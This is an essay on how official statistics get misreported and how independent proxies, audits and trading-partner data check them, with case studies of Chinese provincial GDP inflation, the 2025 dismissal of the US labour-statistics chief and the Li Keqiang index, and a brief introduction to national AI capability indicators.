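# Manipulated official statistics, the independent checks on them, and what they teach about measuring national AI capability

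## Why official figures get misreported and what makes a check independent

In July 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had added 144,000 jobs in May. On 1 August it cut the estimate to 19,000. The cut was large, but the Bureau routinely revises its figures, because it publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have answered and updates it as late answers arrive. In a column in the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025), the economist Michael Strain counted ten downward revisions of more than 100,000 jobs over three decades, and 26 upward ones.

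The jobs figure is an official statistic, a number that a government or an international body publishes as the authoritative measure of something. Most corrections to official statistics are honest, like this one, but sometimes somebody deliberately made the first number wrong. Officials in some Chinese provinces overstated output, Greek governments understated their deficits, Argentina's statistical office published inflation rates that few Argentines believed, and irregular changes to scores discredited the World Bank's Doing Business ranking of countries. Each of these numbers affected something valuable, such as a promotion, compliance with a treaty limit, the cost of a debt or a country's standing.

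Misreporting here means publishing a figure known to be wrong, or arranging the accounts so that they produce a misleading one. An outsider who sees only the published figure often cannot tell misreporting from honest error. People therefore build independent checks, which are audits, repeat measurements or proxies that the body being examined does not control.

### What rewards do to a measure

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the money supply because they wanted to control inflation and could not set it directly. As an intermediate target, each bank picked the definition of the money stock that had had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the property boom would have accounted for some of this, but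 he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst in the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. He told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, published in 1976, as the first to mention the law.

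Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, and part of the pattern he saw may be due to chance. When a central bank picks the steadiest of several statistical relationships, that relationship will have looked steady partly by luck, so it will tend to weaken somewhat even if nobody changes their behaviour. The same caution applies to anyone who picks a proxy because it fitted the past best.

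The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart also points out, more importantly for official statistics, that authorities who set a target want to show they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation they notice among the people below them.

In the same decade, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a broader claim. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions from the final test. They argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal.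 When Soviet planners set factory targets by weight, factories made the heaviest items they could, so a nail factory made its largest nails. Planners could then learn less from the reported tonnage than before, even if it was accurate.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he allowed for exceptions. He thought the US census and the cost-of-living index were fairly resistant to manipulation, and he wanted researchers to study how the institutions behind them worked.

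### Four kinds of manipulation

Crime statistics, one of Campbell's own subjects, furnish an example of each kind.

- Fabrication is entering a number that corresponds to nothing. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick described burglars who won lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he believed they had not committed, and so raised the police's share of solved cases.
- Reclassification moves real events into a more convenient category, within the accounting rules or at their edge. Police under pressure to cut serious crime recorded offences under less serious headings.
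- Withholding is stopping, delaying or never starting the publication of an unwelcome figure. Some police forces left complaints off the books until they had solved them.
- Pressure falls on the people who compile the figure. Larry Greenfeld lost his post as director of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in 2005 after he refused to alter a summary of survey results on traffic stops, a case that appears in the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage BLS Commissioner Firing*.

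Fabrication, reclassification, withholding and pressure on officials leave different evidence. A fabricated number will usually contradict some other record. A reclassified number can pass an audit of the arithmetic because every entry is real, so the auditor has to dispute the classification rules instead. Withholding leaves outsiders with no figure to compare, though its timing may be suspicious. Pressure on officials may never change the figure, and then the only evidence is who lost a job and why.

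### Reported value, true value and proxy

Let *T* be the true value of something, say a province's economic growth in a year, and *R* the value that officials report. Let *m* be any deliberate overstatement and *e* honest error. Then

*R* = *T* + *m* + *e*

Where officials want the figure low, as with a deficit or an inflation rate, *m* is negative. Nobody outside the reporting office sees *T*, *m* or *e* separately. What an outsider can often see is a proxy *P*, a measurable quantity that moves with the truth and stands in for it, such as electricity use. The proxy is a multiple of the true value plus an error of its own:

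*P* = *bT* + *u*

If both quantities are growth rates, *b* is an elasticity: the percentage change in the proxy that goes with a one per cent change in the truth. Dividing the proxy by *b* gives an estimate of the truth, and subtracting that estimate from the reported value leaves

*R* − *P*/*b* = *m* + *e* − *u*/*b*

The unknown *T* cancels, so the gap is the overstatement plus two kinds of noise. This works only if the analyst knows *b*. If the analyst uses a wrong multiplier *c* instead, the gap includes an extra term, *T*(1 − *b*/*c*), that is unrelated to anyone's honesty.

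Suppose a province truthfully reports growth of 6 per cent while its electricity use grows by 3 per cent, because electricity use there grows half as fast as output. An analyst who assumes that the two grow at the same rate will wrongly conclude that the province overstated its growth by three percentage points. The same assumption can also hide a real overstatement. If true growth is 4 per cent, reported growth is 6 per cent, and electricity use grows one and a half times as fast as output, then electricity use also grows by 6 per cent and the analyst will not detect it.

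Calibration means estimating *b* from cases where the official figure deserves trust, so that *m* is zero and the reported value can stand for the truth. It assumes that those cases are honest and that *b* is the same in the place under suspicion. Honest error in the trusted figures biases a simple regression estimate of *b* towards zero, which makes *P*/*b* too large and hides some of the overstatement.

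Noise also limits what a check can show. If the gap between report and proxy is typically two points in trusted cases, a three-point gap in one province proves little. Across thirty provinces with unrelated errors, noise of that size would shift the average gap by only about 0.4 points, so an average gap of three points would be hard to attribute to chance. A wrong *b*, however, shifts every province in the same direction, and averaging does not remove it. One solution is to compare reporters who have a motive to overstate with similar ones who have none. If *b* and true growth are the same in both groups, an error in *b* affects both equally and cancels out, leaving the difference in overstatement.

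### Conditions for a useful check

A check is useful to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It moves with the thing measured.
2. The reporter cannot cheaply alter it.
3. Nobody gains a reward from its value.
4. Its relation to the truth stays stable.

How closely a proxy tracks the true value depends on *b*, how strongly it responds to that value, and *u*, the noise. If the response is weak or the noise is large, the proxy can reveal only very large overstatements.

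Few proxies are impossible to manipulate, so it matters how much manipulating them would cost. A province could run idle machines to raise its electricity use, but it would have to pay for the power, whereas changing a number in a spreadsheet costs almost nothing. The police figures on solved crimes had no such safeguard, because only the police kept a record of the complaints and no outsider could look for the missing ones.

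Campbell noted that in Chicago people distrusted the vote counts, which had elaborate precautions around them, and trusted the census, which had very few. He thought they were right, because the precautions did not make up for the greater temptation to falsify votes. Jobs, money and power depended on votes, while hardly any political decision had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote.

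The relationship between electricity use and output can change without any cheating. An economy that shifts from steel to services uses less electricity per unit of output, so a multiplier estimated when steel dominated will make honestly reported growth look inflated.

A check may also become less reliable over time. Once investors and ministries start quoting a proxy because it is hard to manipulate, somebody has a reason to manipulate it. Campbell shared the common view that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though he noted that the management writer V. F. Ridgway doubted it. The argument for using several indicators depends on their errors being unrelated and on the difficulty of altering them all at once. Two proxies that draw on the same ministry's records offer neither advantage.

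Audits and repeat measurements avoid the problem of calibration because they try to measure the true value directly. But they need access, which the body being examined may be able to refuse, and an auditor whose pay and appointment do not depend on the result.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Official statisticians can come under political pressure even in a long-established democracy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produced the cost-of-living index that Campbell considered fairly resistant, reported on 1 August 2025 that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed by 86 votes to 8. He called the numbers "RIGGED" but gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief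 over disappointing jobs report*).

In the model's terms, Trump was alleging deliberate understatement, a negative *m*, but everything known about the process pointed to *e*. The American Statistical Association says the commissioner has no part in producing the estimates. William Beach, a Trump appointee who held the post before McEntarfer, explained that hundreds of analysts build the numbers, about 40 people who have served under presidents of both parties finalise them, and the commissioner first sees them on the Wednesday before a Friday release.

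Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the Bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republican senators objected. He then nominated Brett Matsumoto, a price specialist who had joined the Bureau in 2015. The commissioner is the only political appointee in an agency of roughly 2,000 people (Smith, *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*). The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Hours earlier, the Bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no evidence of manipulation in the intervening year.

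So there was pressure but, as far as anyone can tell, no misreporting. The dismissal may still have been costly. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost from an index of economic policy uncertainty, which counts newspaper articles that contain certain terms. The index's average rose by half, from 251 in the week before the dismissal to 378 in the week after. Some of that rise came from other news that day, namely the revisions themselves and the resignation of Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The paper subtracts the effect that past revisions of that size would predict. It then attributes a little under a fifth of the remainder to the dismissal, because that was the share of articles on uncertainty that mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau. The result is a rise of 22 points, or 9 per cent.

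They estimate that the extra uncertainty led to roughly $20 billion of lost output, compared with the Bureau's yearly budget of $704 million. The $20 billion figure is much harder to accept than the finding that the dismissal raised uncertainty at all. A looser rule for dividing up the news gives 83 points instead of 22, and the index measures what newspapers print over a few days. Erica Groshen, one of the four economists, also ran the Bureau from 2013 to 2017.

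Ordinary neglect has done more visible damage to the figures. Mutikani reports that more than a third of the Bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and that tight resources had already forced it to shrink its consumer price sample and drop about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 stopped it from collecting the household survey for October, so it published no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in its history. To users of the series, the gap looks much the same as deliberate withholding, though nobody was holding back an unwelcome number. An agency with fewer experienced staff is also less able to resist future pressure.

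### National AI capability indicators

A national AI capability indicator is a published figure meant to show how capable a country's best AI systems are, often given as the number of points or months by which the country leads or trails another. The scores behind it usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Governments cannot observe capability directly, but export controls on chips, subsidies for domestic developers and any agreement between states to slow development all depend on beliefs about who is ahead and by how much. Ministers who have to defend such decisions to a legislature, or negotiate them with a rival, will find it convenient to cite a single number. Developers and governments would then have something to gain from its value, as Chinese provincial officials did from the growth rates they reported.

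## Inflated GDP figures in Chinese provinces

In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, an old heavy-industry province in north-east China, told the provincial legislature that its cities and counties had reported false figures for years. A year later Inner Mongolia and the Binhai New Area, a development zone in the port city of Tianjin, made similar admissions. Economists had already suspected that provincial GDP figures were inflated, because they added up to more than the national figure.

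### How a provincial GDP figure was made

China compiled provincial and national GDP separately. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how local statistical bureaus produced the provincial figures. They started with surveys of large industrial firms, large service firms and officially qualified construction firms, then added data on smaller industrial firms and records from other government departments. From these they calculated value added, which is what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms.

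The bureau also estimated GDP from spending. It took consumption from household surveys and investment from local governments' reports on investment projects. Consumption and investment together usually exceeded production. Because the spending and production estimates have to agree, the bureau attributed the difference to goods and services bought from elsewhere, though it had no trade data to support this.

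The local bureaus were formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) in Beijing, but local governments paid their budgets and decided who was promoted. Local leaders had a strong interest in the figures because they owe their posts to the central government, not to voters. Wei Xiong, an economist who commented on the study when Brookings published it, describes a tournament in which officials of the same rank compete for promotion on economic performance. In 1998 the Communist Party's personnel department added the speed of economic development and the growth of fiscal revenue to the rules for evaluating them.

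Exaggeration also had a price, which Xiong sets out in a simple model. Suppose a province has true GDP *Y* and reports *Y′*. It collects a share *t* of true GDP in tax and hands the centre a share *s* of reported GDP, so it keeps

*tY* − *sY′*

A province with a true GDP of 1,000 billion yuan might collect 20 per cent of that in tax and transfer 10 per cent of its reported GDP to the central government. It would keep 100 billion yuan if it reported honestly, but only 80 billion if it reported a GDP of 1,200 billion. An official who expects promotion soon may accept that loss, and his successor inherits the smaller budget.

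The same formula gives anyone who has already met their target a reason to under-report. Commentators have suspected fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong of holding some output back, partly to reduce transfers and partly as a reserve for a bad year. In the mid-1990s, the provinces' combined GDP was 4 to 6 per cent below the NBS's national figure. After 2003 it was above the national figure, and the excess reached about 6 per cent in 2006 before settling at about 5 per cent. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the 1998 evaluation rules may have caused the excess, though it appeared only about five years after the rules did.

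### What the regions admitted

Press accounts of the admissions tend to mix up three quantities. Fiscal revenue is the money a government takes in from taxes, fees and land. Industrial output, in these cases, means the value added by industrial firms. GDP covers the whole economy, so a false industrial figure distorts it, but a city can inflate its fiscal revenue without changing its GDP.

Liaoning's governor, Chen Qiufa, spoke mainly about fiscal revenue. Citing the National Audit Office, he said that cities and counties had inflated it by more each year from 2011 to 2014. Fortune (2017) reports that revenue was inflated by at least 20 per cent overall, which Chen blamed on city and county officials seeking to advance their careers. Accounts differ on the worst offenders. Tang, in *Chinese province admits to cooking its books*, gives a peak of 23 per cent for some local governments in 2014,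 while Ma (2017), in *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation 'Severe Breach of National Law'*, reports that certain counties claimed twice their real revenue.

The later correction to Liaoning's GDP is a separate figure. *Guangdong, China's largest province, has an economy as big as Spain's* (2017), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), puts it at about 23 per cent. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that the corrected GDP was about 22 per cent below the previous year's figure. Some of that drop may be real, since Liaoning also reported a shrinking economy in 2016.

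Inner Mongolia cut its industrial value added for 2016 by 290 billion yuan, or 40 per cent, according to Caixin's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018). The original figure was therefore about two-thirds higher than the corrected one. The region also cut its fiscal revenue by 26 per cent, according to BOFIT's *New cases of fudged statistics at provincial and local levels* (2018). Its GDP fell by about 11 per cent against the previous year's published figure, and the industrial correction accounts for the whole revision.

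Tianjin's Binhai zone lowered its 2016 GDP figure by 33.4 per cent. It had been counting everything that locally registered companies did, including work they did elsewhere. Caixin's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* explains that the new figure covered only activity inside the zone, as the NBS had long required. The revision was largely a reclassification, since the companies and their output existed, and another district may have counted the same output too. Tianjin's government maintained that the error had not affected the city's overall GDP figure.

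| Place and date of admission | Fiscal revenue | Industrial value added | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaoning, January 2017 | Inflated by about 20% in 2011–2014 | Main part of the GDP correction | Cut by about 22–23% |
| Inner Mongolia, January 2018 | 2016 figure cut by 26% | 2016 figure cut by 40% | About 11% below the previous year's figure |
| Binhai, January 2018 | Exaggerated, size not given | Exaggerated, size not given | 2016 figure cut by 33.4% |

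Correcting an inflated figure can create a false trend. In January 2018 the mayor of Baotou, an industrial city in Inner Mongolia, reported that fiscal revenue had fallen by 49.3 per cent in 2017, to 13.76 billion yuan. The apparent fall came from comparing an honest figure for 2017 with the 27.1 billion that the city had claimed for 2016. Caixin calculated that the true amount for 2016 was about 13 billion.

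### Why officials confessed, and what the false figures had cost

Before the governor spoke, the National Audit Office had criticised Liaoning's figures in 2016, and the party's discipline inspectors had found fabrication throughout the province. Officials elsewhere expected an economic census in early 2019 and a reform that would take the calculation of provincial GDP away from local authorities, and some preferred to admit the problem before Beijing found it. The party had also begun to give growth less weight when it evaluated officials.

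A change of leadership made it easier for Liaoning and Inner Mongolia to admit that they had inflated their GDP. Police had arrested local leaders in both provinces in corruption crackdowns, and overstating GDP was one of the official accusations. The new leaders could blame their predecessors, and Xiong notes that they also benefited from the admission, because a province that looks poorer can ask Beijing for more money.

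Liaoning had a strong financial reason to admit that its figures were false. Chen told the legislature that the inflated revenue had led the central government to cut its transfer payments to the province. He said residents also carried a heavier tax burden because a larger share of the province's funds went to the centre. The finance ministry agreed that the false figures had misdirected state funds. It called them a severe breach of national law, but in the same statement praised Liaoning for admitting to them.

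The harm can be far greater. Xiong's example is the Great Famine of 1959 to 1961, when regional leaders overstated the harvest to support Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. The exaggeration may have led the state to take too much grain from the countryside, and China kept exporting grain in 1959 and 1960 after the famine had spread across the country.

Because there was something to gain from admitting to inflated figures, outsiders have no more reason to trust the size of the admitted errors than the original figures. Working from tax records, Hsieh and colleagues estimate that Liaoning overstated its 2015 GDP by about 9 per cent, less than half of the official correction. For Inner Mongolia, they estimate about 15 per cent, more than the official correction. Liaoning's leaders may have overstated the size of the error. Alternatively, the province may have padded some of its tax records, in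 which case the 9 per cent estimate is too low.

### Checking the national figure

The NBS publishes a national total lower than the sum of the provincial figures, drawing on firm-level survey data, economic censuses and its own records on matters such as land sales, vehicle registration and foreign trade. Hsieh and colleagues asked whether it had lowered the total enough.

After 2003 the provinces' combined GDP exceeded the national figure by 5 per cent. On the production side, all of the excess was in industry. On the spending side it was in investment, where the provinces' total in 2016 exceeded the national figure by about 13 per cent of GDP. The provinces' combined trade balance fell short of the national one by about 8 per cent of GDP, which offset much of the excess investment, because the local bureaus had used trade to make the totals match. Provincial and national consumption figures,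 which came from household surveys, agreed closely. Nobody audited the investment reports or punished false ones, and unlike the industrial survey, the reports were not tied to firms' accounts.

Liaoning's reported investment fell by about 30 per cent in 2015, a year before the province corrected its GDP. To keep total GDP up, the province used its trade balance as the balancing entry, changing it from a deficit of 104 billion yuan to a surplus of 304 billion.

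There were signs that even the lowered national figure was too high. In 2007 the value added in the survey of large industrial firms exceeded all of national industrial GDP, even though the survey left out small firms and the self-employed, so the NBS must have marked the survey figure down. After 2013 the large firms' share of industrial GDP fell by about 6 percentage points in three years. Taken at face value, that meant small businesses, for which the NBS publishes no firm-level data, were growing faster than large ones, though the opposite normally happens as an industry expands.

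#### The estimate from tax records

Value-added tax is charged on a firm's sales minus its purchases, so the revenue should move with industrial value added. Local officials had little to gain from inflating this revenue, because three-quarters of it went to the central government until 2016. A computer network also let the tax authorities compare what buyers and sellers declared.

Tax revenue rose from 10.4 per cent of reported industrial GDP in 2001 to 12.9 per cent in 2007, as collection improved, then dropped to 9.3 per cent by 2016. Between 2009 and 2016 it grew about 3.4 points a year more slowly than reported industrial GDP. Hsieh and colleagues treated the growth in tax revenue as the true growth of industry. Because industry makes up roughly a third of the economy, this lowers estimated GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year.

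The same comparison for wholesale and retail trade brings the reduction to about 1.5 points. The last step adjusts construction. If GDP is smaller than reported while consumption and foreign trade are correct, investment must be smaller too. Most construction output counts as investment, so construction must be revised down as well, which lowers GDP again. Repeating the adjustment until the accounts balance gives a reduction of about 1.8 points a year for 2010 to 2016.

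#### The estimate from other indicators

As a cross-check, Hsieh and colleagues estimated how provincial industrial GDP moved with a set of indicators from 2000 to 2007, then used that relation to predict industrial GDP in later years. The indicators were electricity use, rail freight, exports and imports, taxes owed to the central government, and night lights seen from satellites. The official figures for 2000 to 2007 were more trustworthy than the later ones, but over-reporting had already begun in the late 1990s, so Hsieh and colleagues regard the resulting correction as a minimum.

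They limited the method to industry because China's shift towards services would have changed the relation. When they tried it on total provincial GDP, the gap exceeded 5 points in 2015, which they attributed to the model not accounting for this shift.

| Basis of the estimate | Average nominal growth, 2010–2016 | Below the official rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 11.50% | – |
| Tax records, industry only | 10.37% | 1.1 points |
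| Tax records, industry and trade | 9.96% | 1.5 points |
| Tax records, industry, trade and construction | 9.65% | 1.8 points |
| Indicators, without lights or taxes | 10.88% | 0.6 points |

All of these rates are nominal, so they include inflation. When adjusted with the official price indexes, which the study did not test, official growth is about 2 points a year too high, and official GDP in 2016 is about 13 per cent above the study's estimate. The study's figures also lower China's investment rate for that year from 42.7 to 35.6 per cent of GDP.

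An error in the level of GDP does not necessarily distort its growth rate. If provinces always overstated GDP by 5 per cent and the NBS always took 5 per cent off, national growth would be right. NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate* (2019) reports that local exaggeration increased after 2008 while the NBS went on making the same correction, so national growth was overstated.

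### Objections and the statistics bureau's position

David Dollar, who also commented on the study for Brookings, thought the 1.8-point figure in its abstract was too high. Nearly all of the difference between the tax estimate and the indicator estimate comes from 2010 and 2011. For those two years, the tax records imply that official growth was 3.3 points too high, while the other indicators imply that it was 0.4 points too low. China changed its tax exemptions for exporters around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, so exports could recover for several years without bringing in more tax. Hsieh replied in the discussion that his team had used revenue before export rebates, which deals with rebates but not with Dollar's objection about goods that were exempt from the start.

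The two methods give similar estimates of the overstatement for 2012 to 2016, at 1.3 and 1.0 points a year. Dollar concluded that an overstatement of about 1 point a year was well supported and that the indicator method was easier to defend, which seems the safer reading. Their results also match fairly well on which provinces exaggerated (a correlation of 0.64), though the methods use largely different data.

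Eswar Prasad argued that the true figure might be higher than the official one in places, because services, which made up over half the economy by then, had grown fastest where value-added tax is hardest to collect. He also pointed out that China's growth fluctuates before adjustment for inflation but is smooth after it, which casts doubt on the price indexes. If the indexes are wrong, so is any estimate of real growth that relies on them, including the study's.

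NBS officials do not dispute that provinces exaggerate their figures. Xu Xianchun, then a vice director, wrote in 2014 that local offices inflated investment because regions set unrealistic targets and passed them down to lower governments. The NBS publishes a national total below the sum of the provincial figures and treats the problem as already corrected. The 2018 admissions therefore had no apparent effect on national growth figures, as BOFIT noted at the time.

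The NBS does not publish its corrections province by province, however, so outsiders cannot check them. Xiong suspects that it wants to avoid embarrassing provincial leaders, some of whom sit in the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and far outrank the head of a statistics office. The NBS may also hesitate to report growth well below the central government's announced target. It has also defended its control over GDP data. Prasad recalled a former senior official who presented his own, very different GDP estimates to China's cabinet. Two weeks later the NBS wrote to tell him that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

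### The reforms

The NBS's first step was to bypass local offices. Since 2012, firms have entered their figures directly into an online database that the NBS controls. Local statisticians can no longer change a number before it reaches Beijing, but a firm can still enter a false one if the local government asks it to.

The census measured provincial GDP again, and the NBS used the results to revise the 2018 figures. *Increasing number of Chinese provinces failed to hit their growth targets* (BOFIT, 2020) reports that the revision cut the provinces' combined GDP by more than 1 trillion yuan, which brought the total below national GDP. Tianjin's GDP fell by 30 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that only Binhai's figures had been wrong. Shandong's fell by nearly 1 trillion yuan, the largest amount of any province, although Dollar had counted it among those with fairly reliable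 data. Yunnan's rose by 17 per cent.

The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) also planned to start compiling provincial GDP itself from 2019, so that the provincial total would be "basically consistent" with its national figure. Provincial growth rates for that year, weighted by size, still averaged 6.5 per cent, against 6.1 per cent for the country. But seven of the 31 provinces missed their growth targets by at least a percentage point, a sign that officials felt freer to report bad news or could no longer hide it.

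The central government also tried to weaken officials' motive to inflate GDP. Provincial leaders announced in early 2018 that GDP growth would no longer be the only measure of success, and Hainan stopped using growth, industrial output and investment to assess its local officials. Yunnan, by contrast, ranked its 129 counties every quarter on industrial and investment growth, according to an official notice of January 2026 that the South Korean broadcaster SBS covered in *돈 써서 순위 높이고 통계 조작까지…중, '지방 성과 경쟁' 비판*.

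Between 2022 and 2024, 34 industrial firms in one Yunnan county over-reported their output by a total of 3.5 billion yuan. In another county, officials falsified the records of 284 investment projects, adding more than 4 billion yuan to reported investment. Hsieh and colleagues had found exaggeration in the same two categories, industrial output and investment, a decade before. Online reporting cannot prevent firms from submitting false figures, as they did here. The amounts are small compared with Inner Mongolia's 290 billion, but they come from only two of Yunnan's 129 counties.

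### Nanning's circular land payments

On 28 June 2026 the party's discipline commission and a working group on officials' performance publicised three more cases. In one, Nanning, the capital of the southern region of Guangxi, had overstated its 2024 fiscal revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million). The full notice, published by Xinhua as *中央层面树立和践行正确政绩观学习教育工作专班、中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起政绩观偏差问题* (2026), shows how the city did it.

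1. In earlier years the city had given 15 plots of land, free of charge, to three companies that it owned. The companies had already used the land for public projects and infrastructure.
2. In 2024 the city rewrote the allocation documents. It replaced the original price of zero with prices ranging from 840,000 to 500 million yuan.
3. The companies paid these prices out of their own funds, and the finance department recorded the payments as fiscal revenue.
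4. The finance department sent the money back to the companies as compensation for expropriated land, and they could then pay again.

The city repeated this loop as many as 18 times for one plot. If a company starts with 100 million yuan, then after 18 rounds the city has recorded 1.8 billion yuan of revenue and 1.8 billion of spending, the company has its 100 million back, and nobody has any more money or land than before. Each payment did take place, so to catch the scheme an auditor would have to compare the payments to the companies with the payments from them. Data on electricity use or night lights would not reveal it, because the scheme involved no production.

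Officials in Wangcheng, a district of Changsha, faked the transfer of government buildings to add 1.24 billion yuan to their income, according to a report on a national audit (Caixin, 2017). An audit of 2022 accounts found at least $12 billion of revenue from fake land sales across the country (Business Insider, *China's local governments inflated revenue by $12 billion through phony property sales*, 2023). Nanning did much the same two years later, when a long property slump had cut the land income that cities relied on but the pressure to meet targets remained (Caixin, *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme*, 2026).

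The other two cases also involved accounts that the GDP reforms do not cover. A district of Jiuquan in Gansu province obtained 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds by describing a park's ornamental waterway as flood control. Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, falsely told its superiors in December 2024 that two of its financing companies had paid off all their hidden debt, or government borrowing kept off the official books. Of that debt, 738 million yuan was new borrowing that Beijing had forbidden. Four days before the notice, Caixin's *China Auditor Exposes Local Governments Faking Debt Cleanups* (2026) reported that the national auditor had caught other local governments disguising such debts. Officially, hidden debt had fallen to 10.5 trillion yuan by the end of 2024.

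The June cases do not show whether provincial GDP figures have become more accurate, because they concern revenue, bond money and debt. Cities and districts still report those figures themselves, and Beijing still judges local governments by them. The cases also do not show how common such practices are, because the party chose which ones to publicise. It publicised them as part of a campaign to teach officials a "correct view of political performance", as Wei (2026) explains in *Just how far are China's local officials going*.

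Penalties in Nanning had not yet been imposed. *广西召开书记专题会议* (Luo, 2026) reports that Guangxi's party leadership met on 3 July and declared that the city had broken fiscal rules and the statistics law. It says the leadership ordered an investigation of the officials responsible and checks on every other part of the region.

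## Electricity, rail freight and trade data as checks on Chinese growth

On 12 March 2007 Li Keqiang, then Liaoning's party secretary and later China's prime minister, told US ambassador Clark Randt over dinner that GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable. To judge Liaoning's economy, he looked at how much electricity it consumed, how much cargo its railways carried and how much its banks lent. All other figures, especially GDP, were "for reference only", he said with a smile. Scoop's *Fifth Generation Star Li Keqiang Discusses Domestic Challenges, Trade Relations with Ambassador* reproduces the leaked confidential embassy cable that recorded the conversation. Ten years after the dinner, Liaoning's governor admitted that local governments there had reported false figures.

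Li thought the rail figure was fairly accurate because the railway charges by weight, and the loan figure accurate because banks charge interest. He gave no reason for trusting electricity, but customers pay for that by the unit too. In all three cases, buyer and seller both keep accounts of the payments for each unit, so the figures can be checked against those payments in a way that GDP cannot. An official who added a million tonnes of freight to the record without finding someone to pay for moving it would leave a gap between the railway's tonnage and its revenue.

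Li's own numbers still left room for doubt about Liaoning's reported growth. The official growth rate for 2006 was 12.8 per cent, and electricity consumption rose by 10 per cent. The official rate would be accurate if electricity consumption grew by about 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of economic growth, but nearly three points too high if the two grew at the same rate.

### The Li Keqiang index

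*The Economist* took up Li's hint in 2010 and combined his three indicators into an index for the whole country. According to The Economist's *How to measure China’s true economic growth* (2023), Bloomberg carries a version of it, and it inspired a similar index for India. CME Group's *China’s Li Keqiang Index*, an analysis by the operator of the Chicago futures exchanges, gives the weights:

index = 0.4 × growth in bank loans + 0.4 × growth in electricity use + 0.2 × growth in rail freight

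If loans grow by 14 per cent, electricity use grows by 6 per cent and rail freight shrinks by 4 per cent, the index is 7.2 per cent. Because this is a weighted average of three growth rates and not an estimate of GDP growth, analysts mostly use it to see whether the economy is speeding up or slowing down.

The Li Keqiang index moves far more than official GDP does. It showed a much worse slowdown in 2015 than the official figures did, and a much bigger rebound. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, had already used Li's indicators to argue that growth fell further in 2008 and 2009 than the authorities admitted, and recovered faster in 2010. Electricity output had grown faster than GDP for years, then more slowly during the crisis, then faster again. The think tank thought China was unlikely to be alternating between wasting electricity and saving it.

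Honest figures could produce part of that pattern, because steelworks and cement plants use a great deal of power and cut back hardest in a slump, which should make electricity use swing more than GDP. CME Group similarly notes that the index covers too little of the economy to be as steady as GDP. It also found that copper prices followed the index more closely (a correlation of up to 0.55, a year later) than official GDP (about 0.25). Copper trades on world markets, so this is some outside evidence that the index tracks real activity, though probably industrial demand rather than the whole economy.

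The index has a more basic weakness as an independent check, because all three series come from Chinese state bodies, namely the statistics bureau, the railway authorities and the central bank. Customers pay by the unit, so meter readings and freight bills are hard to falsify, but someone in an office could change the totals. The three series were still less prone to manipulation than GDP in 2007, since no official's promotion depended on them.

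The index also leans towards heavy industry. Services made up about 42 per cent of China's GDP when Li spoke to the ambassador and more than half by the end of 2015, according to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The article quotes Nicholas Lardy, an economist who has long studied China, as saying that health care, education and entertainment create little or no demand for electric power or freight. Li himself wrote in *The Economist* that his three indicators had become less relevant. He had an interest in saying so, because he was prime minister by then and the indicators were making the economy look worse than the official figures did, but the point about services still holds.

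Analysts have tried to improve the index. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Columbia University used satellite images of night lights to choose the weights, giving roughly 60 per cent to loans, 30 per cent to electricity and 10 per cent to rail freight. A later New York Fed paper suggested replacing loans with a broad measure of the money supply, because bank credit had not reflected a government crackdown on lending outside the banks. Mark Kruger, an economist who writes for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, replaced rail tonnage with all freight by rail, water and air, because rail has become less important. Each change makes the index fit the economy better, but none adds data from outside China.

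### Trading partners' exports as an outside yardstick

Goods that China imports also appear in the records of the countries that sold them. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2019), in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, used those records to check China's official growth statistics. They reasoned that a growing economy imports more factory materials and consumer goods, and that foreign customs offices have no apparent motive to misstate exports to China.

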